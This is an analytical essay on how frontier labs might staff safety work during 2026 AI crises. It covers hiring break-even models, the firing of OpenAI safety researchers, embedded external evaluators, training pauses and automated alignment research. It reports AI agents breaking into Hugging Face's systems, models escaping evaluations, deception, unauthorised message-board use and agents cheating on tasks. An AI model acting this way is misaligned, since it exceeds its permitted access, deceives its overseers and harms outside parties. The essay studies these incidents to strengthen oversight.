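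The pattern is still encouraging for a reserve, because even a good researcher is inexperienced with a lab's code in their first week. In the experiment described in *Echoes of AI* (2025), AI assistance made it easier for participants to get started with unfamiliar programming tools. But some people given AI tools also wrote a lot more code, and the paper suggests that whoever took over these larger programs may have needed longer to find their way around them. If a lab's staff and agents produce code faster every month, each new arrival has more to learn.

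Newcomers who write code faster also create more for others to check. A senior manager at BNY Mellon told the interviewers that junior developers' code was sometimes optimised for the wrong things and took colleagues extra time to fix. In the break-even model, AI tools shorten *L* but can increase *m*, and their benefit depends mostly on how much time they save supervisors. Suppose they halve the time a stranger takes to reach a steady output, from six months to three. If they also reduce supervision from 25% to 15% of a colleague's time, break-even falls from 3.9 months to 1.5. If checking the extra output instead raises supervision to 35%, break-even falls only to about 3.3 months.

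Kidd expects the shortage to move towards management. He told The Cognitive Revolution that AI agents would lower the technical skill people need to contribute, and that amplifiers would probably become the most sought-after researchers within a year or two. He also thought people would still need to check the quality of AI output in critical situations. METR's experience in November supports this, since its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

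A newcomer with a capable AI agent might have a working test ready in the first week. If 50 newcomers each produced three tests a week, senior staff would have 150 to check. Spending half an hour on each would take 75 hours a week, almost the full working time of two people, and half an hour is not long to decide whether a test for deception measures what its author thinks it does.

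## Whether lab culture lets newcomers do safety work

Suppose a newcomer's test shows that the new model deceives people when there are no signs of monitoring. The lab benefits only if the newcomer feels able to report the result, managers are willing to delay training or release because of it, and the newcomer stays on safety work long enough to follow it up. These conditions depend on the lab's culture, which includes how people behave in practice as well as what the written policies require. If each condition holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about half of the findings do any good (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). A surge of 40 people would then contribute about as much as 20 would if all three conditions always held.

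Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI. Within a few days in early October 2026, news broke that the company had fired three safety researchers, and the man who had led the writing of its safety reports explained why he had resigned.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In 2025, Balesni and Korbak had led a paper, co-written with Wang, that urged labs to preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Both men joined OpenAI after that, so they were much like the capable outside researchers with contacts across the field that a lab would want from a reserve.

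The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, staff at several AI companies discussed new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal that companies not build them, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt. The three researchers later wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from what he shared, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

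On 1 September, the news site The Information published claims about the design of OpenAI's model Astra, and OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI fired them. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies.

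Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

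Wang says OpenAI cited a different reason in her case, her repeated access to an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the inbox for work, had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny sharing confidential information and believe that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders.

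OpenAI says it found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three described in their public letter. It denies that the firings had anything to do with raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said all three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself.

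People disagree about what information the three researchers mishandled, if any, and why OpenAI acted. Nobody disputes that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, that some of the three messaged Greenblatt on Signal, or that Wang could open the inbox. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company may have legal and ethical reasons to keep quiet. He also reports that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but they were judging largely by OpenAI's record. In April 2024 OpenAI had fired another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

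The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. So far it has not, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. None of the three researchers appears to have sued. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and blamed an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. No court has tested his claims, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

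### Confidentiality against openness

Fellowships teach people to publish their results and discuss them with other organisations. A former Redwood researcher who gets a strange result at a lab would want to ask an old colleague whether it has an innocent explanation. Whichever side is right about the dismissals at OpenAI, a careful newcomer there would probably not ask after them. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral source, and nobody seems to have surveyed OpenAI's staff. But a newcomer has more reason to be nervous than a veteran, because they don't yet know which informal habits the company tolerates.

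Labs have good reasons for confidentiality, some of which concern safety. If a lab discovered a design that made models more capable but hid their reasoning, a leak could help competitors build equally opaque models. After The Information's article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

Newcomers with ties to outside organisations add to the risk of leaks. Someone who plans to return to METR after three months may feel that METR ought to know what they learned. The public evidence that safety researchers leak more than other staff is weak, since it consists mostly of accusations that the researchers deny. However, their contacts make them obvious suspects. If 40 newcomers each stayed in touch with five outside researchers, investigators looking into a leak would have 200 relationships to consider, nearly all of them innocent.

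The line is hardest to draw when the trade secret is itself the safety problem. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and tells its own employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. A newcomer can easily follow that rule, but if they thought a new architecture made the model impossible to monitor, they couldn't explain why to METR.

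The fired researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would help newcomers most. They would also protect the company, because employees who know which channels and subjects it permits are less likely to break the rules by accident.

### Whether a finding can stop a release

On 28 September, three days before the dismissals, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal testing. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and showed more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. The next day, OpenAI released a separate model, GPT-6.1 Sol. The cancellation is good evidence that safety findings can affect launch decisions at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that a newcomer's findings would, because a recruit in their second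 month would first have to convince someone with Jain's standing.

David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, thought the company gave safety too little weight. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI judges whether a model is too risky to release, and had overseen safety reports on 12 major launches. In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October, he blamed the company's culture more than particular rules. He wrote that OpenAI's approach "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

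OpenAI uses what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and fixing it. According to WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson told NPR that this had worked well for chatbots, but that agents act in the world and need much more rigour. He wants labs to run like airports or nuclear power plants, where several independent safeguards prevent one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Such safeguards matter more during a hiring surge, because new people make more mistakes. A lab could take on 40 newcomers fairly safely if it had layers of checks, but not if it depended on each person getting it right.

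Robinson also raises doubts about whether alignment researchers are the right people to hire. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had experience making planes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. Few fellowship alumni are likely to have it either, so hiring only from the reserve would not close that gap. He also said on The Ezra Klein Show, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering problem, because "we don't know how" to solve it. If he is right, extra staff could still detect more problems during a crisis, but the lab shouldn't expect them to find a dependable solution in that time.

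According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a different culture, but considered this next to impossible because everything moved so fast. The 12 launches he covered came about 15 weeks apart on average. If a former fellow needs ten weeks to produce a first useful result, one who arrives on the day of a launch has about five weeks left to influence the next.

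Robinson's critique is one man's view of one company, and people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and the cancelled release supports that. But Joshua Achiam, who still works at OpenAI, called the core of the critique "substantial and correct". Current employees have less to gain from criticising their employer, so his agreement is stronger evidence than another resignation.

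### Whether newcomers stay on safety work

A lab could hire people for safety and later move them to other work. A good programmer is useful almost anywhere in a lab, and some alumni already work at labs in roles outside safety. In the break-even example, a researcher new to the lab needs 3.9 months to make up for the time colleagues spend on them. If the lab moves that person to a product team after three months, the safety team will have done less work than if the lab had never hired them.

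No lab appears to publish how long its safety staff stay in safety jobs, but OpenAI's history is not reassuring. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to Superalignment, a team set up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI then closed the team and spread its work across the research organisation.

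OpenAI's Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, lost two leaders in less than a year. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 to become an intern on a healthcare team, apparently by choice. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI then divided the work among several teams and put governance under a committee whose leadership rotates every year. This arrangement may be reasonable, but a newcomer would have a harder time finding out who can act on a bad result.

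Transformer also looked at ten people who had contributed to a Superalignment grants announcement in December 2023, leaving out administrators and communications staff. Only Mądry, Collin Burns and Nat McAleese were still at OpenAI in May 2024. By late August, Burns had left too, according to Fortune (2024), and Mądry was working on reasoning. So at most one of the ten was still doing safety work at OpenAI about nine months after the announcement.

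Those ten people are a small sample from an unusually turbulent period, and leaving OpenAI doesn't always mean leaving safety. John Schulman, the co-founder who led its alignment work, went to Anthropic. But for a lab in a crisis, it makes little difference whether a trained researcher has moved to a competitor or to another department.

### Who would be willing to join

No published survey seems to cover whether fellowship alumni would work at a frontier lab, let alone in an emergency. In 2024, most fellows in MATS's extension hoped to join a frontier lab, but that was before the incidents and dismissals of 2026.

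Many people evidently think the AI industry is moving too fast but stay in it anyway, perhaps because they expect to do more good inside. Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to pace AI development, and she guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees.

Others have left, including Mrinank Sharma, who resigned in February 2026 as head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to "truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the first-named author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. He gave up shares in the company to be free to criticise it. His scenario depends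 on several dozen outside researchers agreeing to join a company much like the one he had left. These departures suggest what alumni might object to, but not how many would refuse to join.

The terms of working at a lab may matter to researchers as much as their principles do. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI of more than $5 billion because its leaders thought they could be more valuable without accepting it. It then agreed to place researchers at OpenAI. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will work on site there for six weeks, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo is sending six people for four months.

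These people keep their own employers, and some have negotiated rights that a new OpenAI employee would not normally get. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, says that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

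Similar rights might persuade some reluctant alumni to join a lab temporarily. The low estimate of the reserve assumed that a quarter of the 125 people with suitable skills would come. If better terms raised that to 40%, the lab would have 50 candidates instead of 31. These percentages are guesses, and willingness probably varies between labs. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's technical staff take the risks more seriously than people at other labs, though he adds that much of the company does not share that attitude. A useful survey would therefore need separate questions about each lab.

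### Whether a large intake would strengthen safety staff

Forty safety researchers who arrive together might be harder to ignore than one. Many would share mentors or have worked together before, so they would know whom to trust with an awkward result. This seems plausible, but nobody appears to have tested whether such ties make people more willing to report problems. In the OpenAI case, contact with a well-known outside researcher attracted suspicion.

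Staff have forced a lab to change course before. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, about 95% of employees signed a letter demanding his return, and he got his job back. But 40 newcomers at a company of 4,000 people would be only 1% of the staff, and they might be arguing against the chief executive. Their influence would have to come from their evidence and from allies who had been there longer.

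A reserve could even weaken those allies. A senior researcher who threatens to resign over a dangerous release has some power because the lab would struggle to replace them. They would have less power if the lab could call on dozens of trained outsiders. The threat would still matter in a crisis that lasted only a few weeks, because the replacements would need longer than that to learn the job and would have to learn it from the people threatening to leave.

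## What labs did in the emergencies of 2026, and the alternatives to hiring

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had also got into outside systems. Both companies described their responses mainly in terms of moving staff, letting in outside investigators and pausing some training. Anthropic has also published evidence that AI agents can do part of an alignment researcher's job.

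### Moving staff within the company

Anthropic began moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in early April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) gives the April date, whereas Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) makes the transfer look like part of Anthropic's response to the incidents involving its own Claude models. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model had become good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Product teams stopped building most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work. Most had done so by early summer.

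If the engineers stayed for two to three months on average, the transfer supplied 300 to 450 person-months of work. In the break-even example, 50 researchers new to a lab contribute a net 52.5 person-months in their first half-year. The engineers' net contribution was also below their total, because they had to learn new tasks. But they already had contracts, accounts and a working knowledge of the company's code, so Anthropic could skip most of the steps that make hiring slow.

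Very little of this was alignment research. The work included tightening access to model weights, making internal services verify each other's identity, and retiring old infrastructure. Good engineers can do this work without knowing how to test a model for deception. Anthropic says some researchers also moved to safeguards and security, but not how many. They came from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks.

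A separate effort that spring came closer to alignment research. Anthropic had a backlog of unvetted training environments, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and asked the people who had built the environments to test and fix them. Reviewers flagged over 10% of the environments for problems that included opportunities to cheat, and Anthropic didn't use those again until they were fixed. This was useful alignment work, because models that learn to cheat in training can become dangerous in other ways. The people who had built the environments did much of it, and they had time because they weren't allowed to make other changes.

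The transfer did not prevent the July incidents. Anthropic says the work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, which is where its models escaped. It also acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A lab can move 150 engineers onto a problem it has identified, but it needs other skills to find problems it has overlooked. Transferred engineers know the lab's systems but may never have designed an alignment test. MATS alumni have that experience but don't know the systems, so the two groups would probably work well together.

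### Three outsiders and six days at OpenAI

On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let in three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack. Four weeks later, they reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 700 agents had taken part, and explained what the agents seemed to be trying to achieve. The researchers had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, or at most 18 person-days in total, and OpenAI did not pay them.

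OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used without permission. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. The original plan allowed two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data, and they substantially revised their account each time. If they had published after the first visit, their explanation would have been noticeably worse.

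AI agents did most of the reading, and only this allowed so few people to handle so much material. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing on OpenAI's models, or about $22,000 per person-day on site. Their agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, including some errors that the investigators took a while to notice. The agents also often accepted the point of view of whichever agent they were studying. The model that did the analysis had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them. They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that without AI, people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

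The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about what had happened. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. According to The Decoder, METR has said a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months. A lab would need to know those causes before it trained its next model. OpenAI's own staff had to find them while also answering the visitors' questions.

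This was still much faster than hiring, since three people from outside OpenAI produced a detailed report within a month. But they were among the most experienced people in the field, and there are few others like them. By early October, METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR had only 31 full-time-equivalent staff a year earlier, so it can't send experienced teams to many labs at once.

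### Outside evaluators with desks inside the labs

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to go further and give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access. OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November, about nine weeks after Sam Altman's pledge, which is longer than the five to seven weeks it normally takes to choose a new employee. One obstacle was who would decide what to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites an October Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

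Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the hidden text. In METR's assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic, the redactions covered most of the key evidence, which the company said could help other developers move faster. METR published the assessment three weeks after the access announcement, so most of its eleven-week study must have taken place before the announcement.

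Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators examine a narrow subject and need approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with Accenture and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

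Accenture, a consulting company, has far more staff than any safety nonprofit, so it could probably supply more people. But it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since late 2025, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluation work. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab they assess. The connection is a serious weakness for anyone relying on the evaluator's verdict, though a lab that only wants more staff may not mind it.

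At OpenAI, the four outside organisations have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

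If he is right, Goodfire offers the best model so far for using a reserve without hiring anyone. Its researchers bring their own tools and managers, do work the lab needs and return to Goodfire afterwards. The lab doesn't have to persuade them to leave their jobs, and it probably doesn't have to supervise them as closely as it would 40 separate recruits. It still has to give them access, and they can't do other work while they are at OpenAI.

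Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should be in place before anything goes wrong. It says that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. In an emergency, an evaluator who was already inside the lab during training also knows whom to ask and how the systems work. Apollo sells this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest here, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

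### Pausing to buy time

Both labs also slowed some of their own work. The dates for OpenAI come from its *Path to Astra* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and, for September, the Press Trust of India. The dates for Anthropic come from its August account.

| Lab | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | All changes to its environments for reinforcement learning | About a month |
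| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Cyber tests of unreleased models by outside organisations | Until some time in August |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk environments in the training of unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning meant for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
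| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No end date announced |

These pauses were mostly short and partial. Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training environments so it could install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It resumed most of the training once it had a monitor that could block a model's actions before they ran. A team of engineers can build such a monitor in a few weeks, which is too little time for a lab to recruit and train many researchers.

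More people might have shortened some of the pauses. At the end of August, Anthropic was still holding back certain high-risk environments until somebody could review them by hand. If *R* environments each need *h* hours of review, and *n* reviewers can each spare *q* hours a week, the pause lasts

*Rh* / *nq*

weeks. With invented but plausible figures of 200 environments, four hours each and ten reviewers who can spare 20 hours a week, that comes to four weeks. Ten more reviewers would cut it to two. The extra people would have to know the work already, and their judgement would have to be good, because Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings.

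A pause can also free staff to do the work it calls for. Researchers would have time to study the existing model, and engineers to repair old environments, while they can't train new models or add environments. They would also have more time to help newcomers during a hiring surge. A pause therefore works well alongside hiring, since the greatest shortage in a crisis is likely to be the time of people who know the lab's systems.

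The main drawback of a pause is that competitors keep going. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a lab that stopped all progress for two weeks would fall behind by about 8%, and one that stopped for a month by about 19%. That seems like a small loss when the safety problem is serious, and a partial pause should set a lab back less. But a lab that had to pause for six months would miss one and a half doublings, and its leaders would be under great pressure to resume early. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together. No such mechanism existed in 2026, so each company had to decide how much of a lead it was willing to lose.

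### Hiring for safety in the same months

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, chose to recruit. In October, its AI research unit, Seed, announced an Alignment and Preparedness team and began looking worldwide for 10 researchers. The posts are mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The team will work on safety training, automated testing, tools for monitoring and explaining what models do, and preparations for new risks. Seed promised the new team computing power and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build its most advanced models.

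That promise may matter more than the number of posts, given how OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power. Ten researchers is a small start for a company of this size. In February, Seed had nearly 100 open posts in the United States alone, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance hiring for AI team in US*. But in a blog post quoted by IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*, ByteDance described the 10 as an initial intake and said it was committed to the field for the long term.

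ByteDance's hiring drive is therefore better evidence about how a lab starts a safety team than about surge hiring. If ByteDance hired at the pace described in OpenAI's interview guide, it would have chosen its first researchers in late November or December, and some would have had to work out their notice before starting. Because the team was new, they would have few experienced colleagues to learn from. Anthropic was better placed when its emergency came because its alignment science team had already been tripling every year, and the extra people who could help in July were those it had hired the year before.

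### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI systems can join a project in minutes, and a lab can run hundreds of them. The best evidence on how much alignment research they can do is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who might belong to a reserve themselves. They tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten known failures in other models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and revealing private information.

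For each failure, several agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for instance by copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score, which it shared with the others before trying again.

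The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes on each benchmark, or standard set of tests:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

For example, a model that starts at 40% and reaches 85% closes (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.75 of the gap to 100%. The study combined the results from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. So an agent can't get a good score by fixing deception in one kind of conversation and ignoring the rest. The study also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

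The agents made progress on all ten failures. The best-scoring methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. At the reported $4 per agent-hour, five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, excluding the processors used for training. A human researcher in the study, paid $150 an hour, cost $1,200 for eight hours.

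### How fair the comparison with people was

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas on seven of the ten failures from 28 safety researchers. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, which the study's team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

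The human researchers could not use test results to improve their ideas, while the agents did so repeatedly. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while also preserving the model's abilities. Anyone who had tested one of these ideas once would have noticed the problem and might have fixed it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

They also point out that the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all the methods were equally good and only chance separated them, the best of 150 would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four human ideas only about 1. Chance inflates the agents' lead but can't explain all of it, since their methods also worked on unseen tests. The size of the lead also depends on the comparison. On deception, Anthropic's summary compares the 85% of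 the gap that the agents closed with an average of 20% for the human proposals. When it compares the best agent method with the best human idea, the advantage is only 20%.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no clear difference. If that holds for other problems, a lab that can already measure a failure doesn't need many extra people to suggest fixes.

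Anthropic also ran a test closer to an emergency. It gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. Anthropic did not check whether the improvements would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning, and it could not rule out that the agents' methods had damaged abilities it hadn't measured.

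An AI monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks it probably caught most of the attempts, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. The agents also relied heavily on known ideas. Nearly all their methods for stopping models from agreeing with users' mistakes used one published technique.

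### The work left for people

All ten experiments began with failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. Anthropic's problem in July was that its tests had not detected the behaviours involved. It has since added tests for them, and agents may now be able to reduce these behaviours, but someone first had to realise what the tests were missing. AI systems also did badly at designing evaluations in METR's November update.

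Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue more broadly, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of whether a model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues largely accept this, and chose failures with benchmarks so that a fallible human would not have to judge whether each fix had worked.

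The Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it is to check AI work without a benchmark. If 150 methods for reducing deception each have a score, a researcher can examine the top few and ignore the others. The investigators had a thousand pages of AI analysis and no score for judging which pages were right. Reading it all at three minutes a page would take 50 hours, more than six of their 18 person-days at eight hours a day. They also could not rely on the summaries, and checking a claim meant going back to long transcripts that were hard to understand out of context.

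Even if AI does most experiments, a lab in a crisis will still need people to decide what could be wrong with the model, build tests that measure it, check analysis that has no clear right answer, and judge whether the evidence justifies continuing. Most of these jobs require experience, and a few very good people may be more useful than 40 recent fellows. The exception is reviewing flagged transcripts and training environments, because there are many of them and a lab can divide the work into separate cases. Recent fellows could help with that after some practice, if an experienced colleague regularly checks a sample of the warnings they dismiss.

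There may be more of this work in future. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Agents that take over the measurable problems would free people to work on the rest. They would also produce results much faster than people can check them, so a lab that had automated its experiments before a crisis might be short mainly of people whose judgement it trusted.

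## A surge timetable, and what can be arranged beforehand

A lab that wants more people whose judgement it trusts needs to know how soon they could help. It might have three candidates who live in the United States and have the right to work there. One is a former fellow who once worked with the team that needs help and now does independent research. The second is an institute researcher who has spent years at an outside organisation and whose work the lab's staff know. The third is a recent graduate who has just finished a fellowship elsewhere, has no job yet and has never worked with anyone at the lab.

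### Who would help before the crisis ends

The table adds up the time before each person's total output exceeds the time colleagues have spent on them.

| Step | Former fellow | Institute researcher | Recent graduate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and signing | 1 week | 1 week | 2 weeks | Assumed, for a lab in a hurry; OpenAI's usual steps take about 5 to 7 weeks |
| Notice period | None | 2 weeks | None | American custom |
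| Background check | 2 weeks | During notice | 2 weeks | Upper end of the usual American range |
| First day to break-even | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 17 weeks | Assumed |
| Total | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 21 weeks | Sum of the above |

No lab appears to have published how long its own checks take. The break-even times of 3 and 17 weeks come from the earlier examples of a returning fellow and a stranger. For the institute researcher, suppose a colleague spends 15% of their time helping her for two months, and she reaches a colleague's full output after four. The same model gives a break-even time of 2 × 4 × 0.15 = 1.2 months, or about five weeks.

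The institute researcher's check can run during her notice period, which saves two weeks. While the checks run, the lab can set up laptops and accounts, and all three candidates can write tests for open-weight models if their other commitments allow. But they can't learn the lab's internal code until they have accounts.

The next table shows how much work each person would have added by the end of a crisis, after subtracting the colleagues' time. The unit is one month of an experienced colleague's work.

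| Length of crisis | Former fellow | Institute researcher | Recent graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| 6 months | +2.5 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| 18 months | +9.7 | +15.0 | +7.7 |

In a one-month crisis, the former fellow, the institute researcher and the graduate would each take up slightly more time than they contribute. In a six-month crisis, the former fellow and the institute researcher would both help considerably, while the graduate would add about two weeks of work. A British contract with three months' notice would cut the institute researcher's six-month contribution from 3.0 months of work to 0.7. Over 18 months all three would be useful, but by then the lab could also have trained a complete beginner. The 18-month figures for the former fellow and the graduate are probably too low, because in the model their output never rises above 60% of a colleague's.

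A lab won't know at the start how long a crisis will last. If it hired 40 recent graduates and had to make its decision after three months, it would have lost about 12 months of work. It should therefore call former fellows and experienced researchers first, and hire strangers only if it expects to need them for more than about five months. If the government classified the project, anyone without a clearance would probably miss a six-month crisis.

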